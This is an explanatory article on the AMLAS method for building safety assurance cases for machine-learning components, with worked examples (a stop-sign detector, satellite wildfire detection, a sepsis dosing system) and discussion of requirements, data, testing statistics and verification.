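# Assurance cases for machine-learning components: AMLAS and related methods

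## What an assurance case is, and why learned components changed it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When the claim is that the system is acceptably safe, engineers call it a safety case. An assurance case lets someone other than the builders, often a regulator, follow the reasoning from evidence to claim and find faults in it.

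Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, adopt a common definition of an assurance case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" about "a given application in a given operating environment". The operating environment matters because, as *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) points out, a humanoid robot in a retirement home may be physically the same as one in a factory, but the hazards differ. The two robots therefore need different assurance cases.

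Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, air traffic control and medical devices already require safety cases. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning (ML) needs them for much the same reason that software did when it first spread into safety-related systems. Safety practice has not settled and designs vary widely, so developers have to explain why what they did was enough. Their method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), produces a safety case for an ML component, meaning a learned model and the hardware and software that run it inside a larger system.

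### A small example

Engineers in many industries draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard diagram language. GSN calls a claim a goal. A strategy is how the author breaks a goal into smaller goals, and a justification gives the reason for that choice. Context states the conditions under which a goal holds, and an assumption is something the author takes as true without arguing for it. The breakdown ends in pieces of evidence, which GSN calls solutions.

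The argument below is about the part of a self-driving car that recognises stop signs. Its top level follows the AMLAS argument. The requirement comes from a worked example that Hawkins (2025) wrote for the British Standards Institution (BSI), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*.

- Goal 1: The stop-sign detector satisfies its safety requirement wherever the car is meant to drive.
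  - Context: descriptions of the car, the detector, and the roads and weather they will meet. Also the requirement itself: the detector shall find stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the video frames where a sign exists within 80 metres.
  - Assumption: the car's safety engineers set this requirement correctly.
  - Strategy: argue about the model's development and its deployment separately.
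  - Justification: a model can lose accuracy when engineers compress it to fit the car's own computer.
- Goal 2 (supports Goal 1): The trained model satisfies the requirement on images that its developers have not seen.
  - Solution: the results of independent tests.
- Goal 3 (supports Goal 1): The model still satisfies the requirement on the car's computer.
  - Solution: the results of the same tests, rerun on that computer.
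- Goal 4 (supports Goal 2): The test images are representative of the roads and weather in the context.
  - No solution yet. GSN has a special mark for such an undeveloped goal.

A reviewer who distrusts the conclusion can now identify which part of the argument is wrong. If the test images all show dry roads, for example, Goal 4 fails, and so does Goal 2. If the assumption is false, Goal 1 could be true and the car still dangerous, because the detector would be meeting a requirement that was too lax. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption at the top of the AMLAS argument and leave its proof to the safety case for the whole system.

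Goal 1 also omits the model's general accuracy. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues insist that the claim and its evidence must concern the requirements that reflect the component's contribution to the system's safety, and that an impressive performance figure is no substitute. They also want a separate "confidence argument" for each thing the main claim depends on, including the requirements, the data, the model and the test results. Goal 4 is a small part of one such argument.

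### Argument patterns, and how copying them can mislead

Writing such an argument from scratch takes considerable effort, so engineers reuse old ones. An argument pattern is a reusable argument with blanks that each project fills in with its own claims and evidence. In GSN, curly brackets mark the blanks. A pattern might contain the goal "{model} satisfies {ML safety requirements} in {operating environment}", which a project instantiates by filling in all three blanks.

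Reuse spreads good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that it can be dangerous when someone applies an argument where it doesn't belong. Picardi and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model for UK hospitals, whose developers support the claim that their data are complete by showing that the training set contains scans from all four models of MRI machine in use there. If another team copied that argument for a country whose hospitals use a fifth machine, the statement about the training set would still be true and the diagram would look just as sound, but the evidence would no longer support the claim. An explicit pattern offers some protection because it separates the general shape of the argument from the details of one project and marks what the next team must replace, but it can't ensure that the team thinks about the replacements.

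A pattern also doesn't specify which evidence to produce or how to produce it. Picardi and colleagues therefore paired their patterns with a development process that generates the evidence, and AMLAS keeps that pairing. Paterson and colleagues consider the pairing the main advance over earlier safety-case templates for ML, which in their view gave no guidance on linking the argument to development.

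### When data replace the specification

In supervised learning, developers start from a set of examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, such as a photograph, and each y is its correct label, such as "stop sign", which a person has usually supplied. The developers assume that y = f(x) for some unknown function f, and they look for a function h that approximates f. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside h, called its parameters, to reduce the loss, which measures how far h is from f. The developers want h to generalise, which means also working on inputs that were not among the examples. A single high-definition video frame holds over six million values, so no data set can come close to containing every picture that a car's camera might take.

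Assurance of conventional software relies heavily on a written specification. Engineers state what the program must do, refine that statement in steps, and check the code against it. Nobody writes down the function that a learned component should compute. If they could, they would have little need for machine learning, which is most useful for problems that ordinary programming handles badly. Paterson and colleagues describe the data as an encoding of the component's specification, so a gap in the data is a gap in the specification, even though no document shows it. Picardi and colleagues give the example of pedestrians pushing bicycles, whom earlier systems had failed to handle. Reviewing code would not have revealed this problem. The remedy is a requirement that the training set contain enough of these pedestrians, and the evidence is an analysis of the data.

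The development work differs too. Collecting and augmenting data, choosing a type of model, and setting the values that control training have no counterpart in traditional software development, and each can introduce faults. Paterson and colleagues therefore hold that the established assurance methods for software components do not apply to ML components. McDermid and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, sound more conservative. They write that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", though these need supplementing. I think the two positions are compatible only because they concern different levels. Hazard analysis still works for the whole car, even though an ML component can't be checked line by line against its specification.

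Writing a better specification is difficult because people are good at tasks whose goals they have only partly defined. In an example adapted from McDermid and colleagues, a person who sets out to drive from York to London fills in the details on the way, using an understanding of the world that a machine lacks. Safety engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people mean by a task and what they manage to specify.

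An ML safety requirement restates a safety requirement as something measurable about the model's outputs. For example, Hawkins and colleagues suggest a requirement at the level of the car that the detector, at 50 metres from a crossing, identify pedestrians "on or close to the crossing in their correct position". A phrase like "close to" has no direct meaning for a model that outputs rectangles around objects, so the requirement on the model is that no box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

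Compliance with that rule can be measured, but the rule captures only part of the intent. It applies only to the boxes that the model produces, so a detector that drew no boxes would satisfy it. It needs a companion rule about missed pedestrians, and somebody must also decide what "the whole pedestrian" means when a parked van hides half of one. More rules would capture more of the intent, but no test of the model against the rules can show that they are the right rules, so that needs a separate argument.

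### How AMLAS came about

The method grew out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a programme on the safety of robots and autonomous systems that the University of York (2017) announced in November 2017. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a UK charity that funds engineering research and safety work, provided £10m of the £12m budget, and the university provided the other £2m. The programme was to start in January 2018 and run for an initial five years, directed by John McDermid, a professor of software engineering.

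Members of the programme first developed an argument pattern for models that help to diagnose retinal disease. In 2020 Picardi and colleagues generalised it, added the patterns for confidence arguments, and set out a five-stage process, based partly on conversations with organisations building ML components for safety-related tasks. Colin Paterson presented the process at a workshop on AI safety in New York that February. The full guidance, now with six stages, followed on 4 February 2021, according to the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021). The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's current web page, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, gives 2022 as the launch year. That looks like a mistake, since the guidance is dated February 2021, though a prototype software tool for AMLAS did come out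 in May 2022. The peer-reviewed account by Paterson and colleagues appeared in the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* in 2025.

By then the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, again a partnership of the foundation and the university, had succeeded the programme. It launched in April 2024 and is still active. Lloyd's Register Foundation's page *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes a £10m partnership but gives the value of the grant as £13.9m over 2017–2028, a period that includes the earlier programme.

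### The six stages

1. ML safety assurance scoping: engineers establish what the component does within the system and which of the system's safety requirements it must help to meet.
2. ML requirements assurance: they translate those into ML safety requirements and check that the translation has kept the original intent.
3. Data management assurance: they decide what the data must be like, gather them, and check the result.
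4. Model learning assurance: developers train candidate models and test them until one appears to meet the ML safety requirements.
5. Model verification assurance: testers examine that model independently, on data that played no part in its development.
6. Model deployment assurance: engineers integrate the model into the real system and show that the system's safety requirements still hold there.

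At the end of each stage, the team instantiates that stage's argument pattern, and together the instantiated patterns form the safety case for the component. This work runs alongside development and is iterative. If verification reveals conditions in which the model violates a requirement, the team may have to return to stage 2 to revise the model's robustness requirements, and then to stage 3 for more data.

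### What the method leaves out

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component of a system. The system's safety requirements, including how much risk is acceptable, are set outside AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues say the guidance should not be used in isolation from other standards.

They also wrote it mainly for offline supervised learning, in which training finishes before the system enters service. They suggest that other kinds of ML, such as reinforcement learning, "may also benefit", particularly from the stages on requirements and data. Paterson and colleagues add in a footnote that they are mainly concerned with traditional components, such as neural networks that classify images, rather than generative models such as large language models. They list assurance throughout a system's working life as future work, whereas the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US military's research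 agency, aimed to provide assurance from design through operation.

The York group concedes a further limit, which bothers me more as a gap in the standard of proof than in scope.

McDermid and colleagues write that their approach, AMLAS and its companion methods, "is not precise about the level of evidence needed", and that the same is true of the standards. Two teams could follow all six stages faithfully and still do very different amounts of testing. Someone else, usually an assessor or a regulator, has to decide how much is enough.

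### Companion methods and standards

York addressed the restriction to components with its own method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), published in August 2022. SACE has eight stages and produces a safety case for the whole autonomous system. It starts from the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which its developers claim safety, and identifies hazards scenario by scenario. One stage covers what the system should do when it leaves that domain and no human can sensibly take over. The design stage applies AMLAS to any elements that use ML. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* quotes Richard Hawkins as saying that the ML safety case "fits into the system safety case".

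Carmakers have a sector-specific alternative, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm that a car causes when nothing in it has broken, for instance because its perception was not good enough for the situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied and change too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee a low enough risk. The document focuses instead on principles for building an assurance argument for each project, and includes a clause and an annex on the form of such arguments. Like AMLAS, it does not cover hazard analysis.

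Paterson and colleagues name ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. It is hard to judge from that how much of the specification's text came from York, but the specification and AMLAS are certainly close. Hawkins, an AMLAS author, sits on the BSI committee that mirrors the ISO one, and his worked example applies the specification to the same stop-sign detector that the journal article uses to illustrate AMLAS.

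The specification remains in force, but ISO has marked it for revision. On 7 October 2026 ISO added two projects for full International Standards to its work programme. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements. Both are at an early stage, so engineers have to work with the 2024 text for now.

The University of York reports that project partners in healthcare who appraised AMLAS found that it aligned closely with actual practice but needed more detail on some matters specific to the sector. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* supplies such detail and is meant to be read alongside AMLAS. For defence, Paterson and colleagues point to a "biscuit book" on the assurance of AI and autonomous systems from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory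 (Dstl). Both documents are guidance, and neither makes AMLAS a legal requirement.

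## Setting the safety requirements and the data requirements

In the first three stages of AMLAS, as Hawkins and colleagues describe them, a team derives requirements for the model from the hazards of the whole system, then derives requirements for the data from the model requirements.

| Stage | Inputs | Decision | Output | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the ML component | Which requirements the component must help to meet | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component satisfies these requirements in the described environment |
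| 2. Requirements | The allocated requirements | Which measurable properties of the model's output stand for them, and with what thresholds | ML safety requirements; results of validating them | The ML safety requirements are a valid translation, and the model satisfies them |
| 3. Data | The ML safety requirements | What the data must be like, and whether the data obtained are good enough | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |

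### From a hazard to a requirement on the detector

A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction at speed. Paterson and colleagues therefore begin their stop-sign example with the acceptable number of misses, which a team might set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. If that number is given per 1,000 miles, dividing it by the number of stop signs the car will pass in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one of them.

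That figure still describes the car. The detector examines single video frames and gets many chances at each sign, so the number of frames it must get right depends on the camera's frame rate and on how the car's decision software combines the results. The distance at which detection must begin depends on the car's top speed and on how well it brakes on a bad road. From such factors Paterson and colleagues arrive at three safety requirements (SRs):

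- SR1, the requirement from the earlier stop-sign argument: the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- SR2: in each frame, the probability of reporting a stop sign on the route where none exists is below 1%.
- SR3: the detector places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

SR2 is needed because a car that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. SR3 covers signs that apply only to some of the traffic. If the detector places a motorway exit's stop sign on the main carriageway, the car might stop there. None of the three requirements mentions machine learning, and they would apply equally to a detector that worked another way.

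The numbers have to be judged together with the rest of the car. At an assumed 30 frames a second, the camera delivers 1,800 frames a minute, so an error rate of 1% permits about 18 false detections a minute. A car that braked for each of them would be dangerous, so the decision software must not act on single frames. Errors in successive frames are not independent, because an advertising board that resembles a stop sign in one frame will probably resemble one in the next. If they were independent, three in a row would occur about once in nine hours of driving. The team therefore also needs to know how long runs of errors last, which a limit per frame does not control.

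SR1 raises a similar question. At 30 mph, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, or 180 frames, and the detector may miss the sign in nine of them, which is probably harmless. But if a team pooled the frames from all signs before calculating the detection rate, a detector could miss one sign in twenty in every frame and still meet the 95% requirement. The words "any stop sign" rule this out only if the team tests each sign, or each kind of sign, separately.

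Hawkins and colleagues also allow a team to set a less demanding requirement for the detector where a component without machine learning provides a backup. A human supervisor may justify this too, but the team must then account for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

### From metres and frames to a metric

In stage 2, Paterson and colleagues translate all three requirements into a single threshold, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for the detector on stop signs.

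To calculate mean average precision, testers compare each box the detector draws with the correct box around the sign. The intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and a detection counts as correct if its IoU exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and as testers accept less confident boxes, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision is the mean of that area over several classes, several IoU thresholds, or both. The example's requirement includes no IoU threshold, although the result depends heavily on which one is used.

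The metric partly reflects each safety requirement, through recall for SR1, precision for SR2 and overlap for SR3, but a detector can pass on this metric and still violate all three requirements.

Suppose that 5% of the stop signs in the test images are hand-held signs that road workers use, and that the detector misses all of them. If it finds every other sign without a false detection, its average precision is 0.95, well above the threshold. SR1 covers any stop sign, so the detector still violates it whenever a road worker holds one up.

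SR2 limits false detections per frame, whereas precision measures them against the number of detections. Most frames from a real drive contain no stop sign. If most of the test images contain one, the detector has few opportunities to make the false detections that SR2 limits.

For SR3, Paterson and colleagues ask the team to justify the threshold by calculating real distances from the video images and showing that an IoU that violates the metric also violates the 1.2-metre limit. As worded, this check would show only that the metric never rejects a box within the limit. Safety depends on the converse, that the metric never accepts a box outside the limit. For example, a sign 80 metres away might appear ten pixels wide and ten high. A box of eleven pixels by eleven around it has an IoU of 0.83, which most testers would accept, but a car that judges distance from apparent size would place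 the sign about seven metres too close.

AMLAS also calls for a robustness requirement. In the example, the 0.90 must hold as six features of the environment vary: rain, fog and glare angle (four levels each), and ambient light, obscuration and damage (three levels each). Testers would find that a detector failed in fog if they calculated the metric separately for foggy images. They would still miss the problem with hand-held signs, because none of the six features distinguishes them from other signs.

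Hawkins and colleagues describe two common ways to validate such a translation. Domain experts can review it, or engineers can simulate a system that meets the ML safety requirements and check whether it behaves safely. Simulation is the more thorough test if engineers make the simulated detector's permitted errors as hard for the system to handle as possible, for instance by concentrating them all on one sign.

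Paterson and colleagues themselves write that a single value can rarely serve as a safety threshold, and list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. A separate measure for each safety requirement would be easier to defend than the single figure in the example.

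### What the data must be like

In stage 3, the team writes requirements for four properties of the data. Paterson and colleagues give an example requirement for each property, then describe how a team might respond when the available data don't meet the requirements.

| Property | Requirement in the example | What the team has, and what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: how well the data match the operating domain | Images represent those from the car's own camera and show only signs found on UK roads | The camera differs, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. The images come from Germany, so the team removes those with irrelevant signs |
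| Completeness: how well the data cover the listed conditions | Samples exist for each viable combination of the six features | Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones |
| Accuracy: how correct the samples and labels are | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trains its labellers and checks a random sample of their boxes |
| Balance: how the samples are distributed | Every sign in the Highway Code has an equal number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |

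Merging the wildlife warnings does no harm if the car should react the same way to deer and ducks. Removing German signs satisfies the requirement as written, but the remaining images still show German roads, where traffic keeps to the right. The team would need to argue that this makes no difference to the detector, or collect British images.

A dataset with equal numbers of each sign can still be imbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues cite DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure. Male patients supplied 93.6% of its training data, and including equal numbers of healthy and sick patients would not by itself have corrected that.

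Completeness is the hardest property to achieve. The six features give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for a single type of sign. With 100 images of each combination, a team would need 172,800 pictures of stop signs, including some of signs that are badly damaged, half hidden and in dense fog all at once. Counting images one feature at a time can miss gaps, because a data set may have many rainy images and many dark ones but none that are both.

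The team can first rule out combinations that are not viable, giving a reason for each. It can then look for more real images, alter existing ones or use a simulator. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to record any such additions and show that the differences between simulation and reality do not matter for safety. They accept that most practical systems will still have gaps, so the team must identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. The expense or danger of collecting the data explains a gap, but it is not evidence that the detector will work in the missing conditions. Without such evidence, it is sensible to exclude those conditions from the operating domain.

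The team divides the data into three sets. Developers use the development data to train and adjust models, and the internal test data to decide whether a model is ready for release. Other people collect the verification data, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keep this data hidden from the developers. If developers saw a difficult image, they could find a model that handles that image but not similar ones.

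### When the labels are wrong

Labels can be inaccurate even when experts supply them. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. They report that the same model made 30% fewer errors after the labels changed from the majority vote of three specialists to a consensus the specialists reached through discussion.

The study supports the general point better than it supports that comparison. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade images separately and then resolve their disagreements face to face. The majority vote had missed 11.9% of the cases of moderate or worse disease that the specialists eventually agreed on. But the researchers used the agreed labels only to tune and test their model, not to train it. For moderate or worse disease, their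 final model had an area under the curve of 0.986 (1 is perfect) against either set of labels. The abstract of the journal version (Rahimy, Karth and Peng, 2018) reports that the area under the curve rose from 0.934 to 0.986, but attributes the rise to the agreed labels and higher-resolution images together.

The more useful result for an assurance case is that poor test labels can hide a real improvement in a model. When Krause and colleagues judged models against the majority vote, higher resolution had no clear effect on the detection of mild or worse disease, but against the agreed labels it raised the score from 0.930 to 0.986. Poor labels could presumably hide a fault as well. In another study of retinal screening, *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, reviewers re-examined 880 images that people had labelled positive and a model had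 not, and agreed with the model on 560.

### A satellite wildfire alert

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a planned group of eight small satellites. A neural network on each satellite marks the burning pixels in an image, and the satellite sends a short text alert to the ground. The first region of interest was Oregon.

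The team identified two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they respond to one that does not exist. From these it derived four system requirements. The service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, identify 95% of active fires, and raise no more false alerts than NASA's existing service. The team did not allocate the three-hour limit to the ML component, because reporting time depends far more on the time between satellite passes than on the network.

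Each of the other three became a separate ML safety requirement. The area the network marks must extend less than six pixels (180 metres on the ground) beyond the real fire. The network must find 95% of fires, which matches the existing service, and must raise no more than 52 false alerts a month. A fourth requirement applies these to listed land types, fire sizes, cloud levels, times of day and seasons.

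This translation is easier to follow than the stop-sign one, but it also loses some of the original meaning. The system requirement covers all active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures, while the ML requirements exclude weak fires, fires smaller than 30 metres by 30, and fires at night. The limit of 52 false alerts a month is the existing service's average for the whole United States, so a system could meet it while producing that many in Oregon alone.

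The team used Landsat-8 satellite images of South America, all from 2018. An algorithm had labelled them, and it sometimes labelled intense heat in cities as fire. The team chose areas of Chile and Argentina whose large temperate rainforests made them relevant to Oregon. Fire occupies few pixels in most images, so a network that never reported a fire could still classify nearly every pixel correctly. The team therefore rejected pixel accuracy as a metric and used IoU, according to the University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*.

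In internal tests on 1,000 image tiles, the network missed eight fires and raised no false alerts. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that it found 99.2% of fires, but that figure is a share of all tiles. If some tiles contained no fire, the network missed a larger share of fires than 0.8%. It still met the 95% requirement as long as at least 160 tiles contained a fire. The absence of false alerts is weaker evidence, because the University of York warns that some tiles were probably labelled as having fires that did not exist.

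All the urban images in the independent verification set came from the Tokyo area, and all of them failed because of false detections. The mislabelled city heat in the development data would explain this, though the team did not trace the cause. The team recorded urban areas as a limitation on the system's use.

The team then simulated satellite passes over Oregon, running the network on hardware like that planned for the satellites. Because there was no reliable record of the actual fires, people judged the detections by eye under three sets of rules. They counted no false alerts under the most generous rules, 27 under the moderate rules and 96 under the strictest. Hawkins and colleagues say the strictest result "marginally missed" the limit of 52, but it exceeds the limit by 85%. The counts also come from simulated passes rather than a month of operation, so even the moderate result may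 not be reassuring.

Some errors were easier to handle outside the network. The network can't distinguish a wildfire from a controlled burn. According to the University of York, the team therefore had the satellite send a compressed image with each alert so that an expert on the ground could decide which it was.

### The AI Clinician for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses are hard to determine. The AI Clinician recommends doses of both. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It assigns each four-hour block of a patient's stay to one of 750 states and suggests doses for that state. Its developers used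 reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of correct labels. The original reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) had no expert consensus on safe doses and no good simulator. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous scenarios, covering too little and too much of each treatment. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

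| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| B. Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| C. Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
| D. Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 37.4% |

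The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a value they found by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, about 6% fewer than the clinicians, and the retrained version recommended 18,929, or 12% fewer. The original system did better than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, which covered only 661 decision points, the difference was not statistically significant.

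The improvement is modest. The retrained system still recommended an unsafe decision at 1.9% of the points (compared with 2.2% for clinicians) because a penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it. If the requirement had been to never recommend these treatments, the system would have failed it thousands of times.

It is also doubtful whether all these decisions were unsafe. Clinicians made the "unsafe" choice for more than half of the patients in scenarios A and C, which suggests that they often had a reason. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may have been near the end of life, and that others, such as some with bleeding around the brain, may have needed unusually high blood pressure. The records did not always contain such reasons. This concerns the data as much as the requirements, but the project did not carry out AMLAS's data-management stage. Festor and colleagues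 refer to the original publication on the AI Clinician for the balance, accuracy and completeness of the data.

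## Training, verifying and monitoring the model

Once a team has its requirements and data, it trains a model, has other people test it, and installs it in the system (stages 4 to 6 of AMLAS). Tests before release can support a claim about the conditions the testers sampled, but they can't show that the system will stay in those conditions.

### Choosing among models that pass

In stage 4, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to keep a development log that justifies each important decision, including the type of model, the software tools and the training settings. An entry might explain that the developers chose a classification threshold to keep false positives below a certain number. The log is the evidence that the development approach was appropriate. It also helps when a model fails a test, because the developers have no faulty line of code to correct and must work out which earlier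 choice to change.

In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used type of object-detection network, because others have used it in autonomous driving. They start from the parameters of a network built for an autonomous truck, reasoning that a car and a truck meet similar scenes. Recording this reasoning in the log does not show that it is correct. A truck's camera probably sits higher than a car's, and only tests on images from the car can show whether that matters.

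Training is partly random, so repeated runs produce different models, and several may meet every requirement on the internal test data. Paterson and colleagues would compare the models' missed signs and false detections and select a Pareto-optimal model, meaning that no other candidate makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. More than one model may be Pareto-optimal, so developers still have to decide how many false detections they would accept to avoid one missed sign. Hawkins and colleagues add that the right trade-off may differ between rural and urban areas.

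### How many tests are enough

In stage 5, people outside the development team test the chosen model on the verification data. Hawkins and colleagues want testers to be more independent for more critical models, and to come from a separate organisation for the most critical ones. Paterson and colleagues would add images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. To estimate the failure rate on ordinary roads, the team would need a random sample, because these added images are chosen to be extreme or difficult.

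AMLAS does not specify a number of tests, but statistics can provide a minimum. If a detector fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent, randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, that chance is just under 5%. Testers who see no failures in 299 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is under 1%. To allow for one failure, they need 473 tests.

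That result applies to the mixture of conditions in the sample. To support the same claim separately for each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions in the stop-sign example, the team would need 1,728 × 299 = 516,672 tests without a failure. Each claim would still have a 5% risk of error. If the true failure rate were exactly 1% in every combination, about 86 of them would pass by chance. For 95% confidence in all 1,728 claims at once, the team would need about 1,040 tests of each combination, or 1.8 million in total.

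The same arithmetic explains why developers can't rely on the internal test results of the model they selected. If 100 candidates each had a failure rate of 1%, about five would pass 299 tests without an error, and the developers might pick one of those five believing it was better than the rest.

Assuming that test images are independent can greatly overstate the amount of evidence they provide. At 30 frames a second, 299 frames last about ten seconds and may show only one sign. Results in successive frames are related, so those ten seconds are closer to one test than to 299. Images from the same road, day or camera are also related, though less obviously.

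### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model has a stated property. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. A network h is locally robust at an image x, within a bound ε, if h(x′) = h(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. A verification program may prove this or find a counterexample.

A robustness proof covers far more images than anyone could test, but they are all close to a single original. It shows only that the network's answer stays the same across those images. If the network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, a robustness proof at that image shows that it misclassifies all the neighbouring images in the same way.

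Hawkins and colleagues warn that a guarantee for pixel changes below 0.06 reveals little about how a model performs in rain. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), 0.06 is a slight change in brightness. One bright streak of rain across a dark part of the image might change some pixels by 0.5, so the proof would not cover the rainy image. Most of the images it does cover contain faint speckle that no weather would produce.

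DeepCert, a tool from Paterson and colleagues, replaces the bound on pixel changes with a model of a real condition, such as fog. A simple model of fog blends every pixel with the fog's colour g, so that x′ = (1 − ε)x + εg, where ε runs from 0 (clear air) to 1 (only fog). Pixels may then change a lot, but only as fog would change them.

In the stop-sign example, the detector falls below its required precision when ε exceeds 0.5. That threshold is illustrative. A team that had measured a real detector's threshold would still have to convert it to metres of visibility and show that fog in the operating domain gets no thicker than that. It would also have to check the fog model, because the simple blend above treats near and distant signs alike, whereas real fog hides distant ones more.

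Proofs about a neural network are easier to interpret when its inputs are a few physical quantities. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Researchers proved that it gives no inconsistent alerts in certain regions of its input space. Because those inputs include distance and speed, an engineer can tell which encounters the proof covers. Proofs about image networks are harder to interpret and to compute, and Paterson and colleagues say the methods do not scale to many networks used in industry.

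### From a list of errors to a list of assumptions

In stage 6, the team installs the model on its intended hardware and tests the whole system. The 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues centres this stage on an "erroneous behaviour log", in which the team records the wrong outputs it expects from the model and the wrong inputs it expects the model to receive, so that engineers can design responses. For example, a detector may lose a pedestrian for a few frames when something blocks the camera's view. The car can ignore the gap because a person cannot disappear for a few frames.

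In their 2025 article, Paterson and colleagues use a "deployment assumptions log" instead. It lists the hardware, sensors, software libraries and kinds of input that the team expects. If the car's computer uses a different library, for example, the team has a reason to rerun the verification tests on that computer.

The new log covers the conditions under which the test results remain valid, whereas the old one covered how the model would fail. A team needs both, because a stop-sign detector that misses 5% of frames can meet its requirement while every assumption holds, and the rest of the car still has to cope with the misses. The 2021 guidance already called for monitoring assumptions. The 2025 article still calls for recovery mechanisms but no longer includes a document for the predicted errors.

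Paterson and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component during use and can trigger a switch to a backup. In offline monitoring, people review whether the safety requirements are still suitable. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. During deployment, users found that the system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the designers had not identified. This finding led to a re-evaluation of the hazard analysis from stage 1.

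### SMIRK, a complete case in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) report taking a component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, through all six stages of AMLAS. They produced all 34 artefacts (documents, data sets and test results) listed in the 2021 version of the method. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators, although the creators did give them a workshop.

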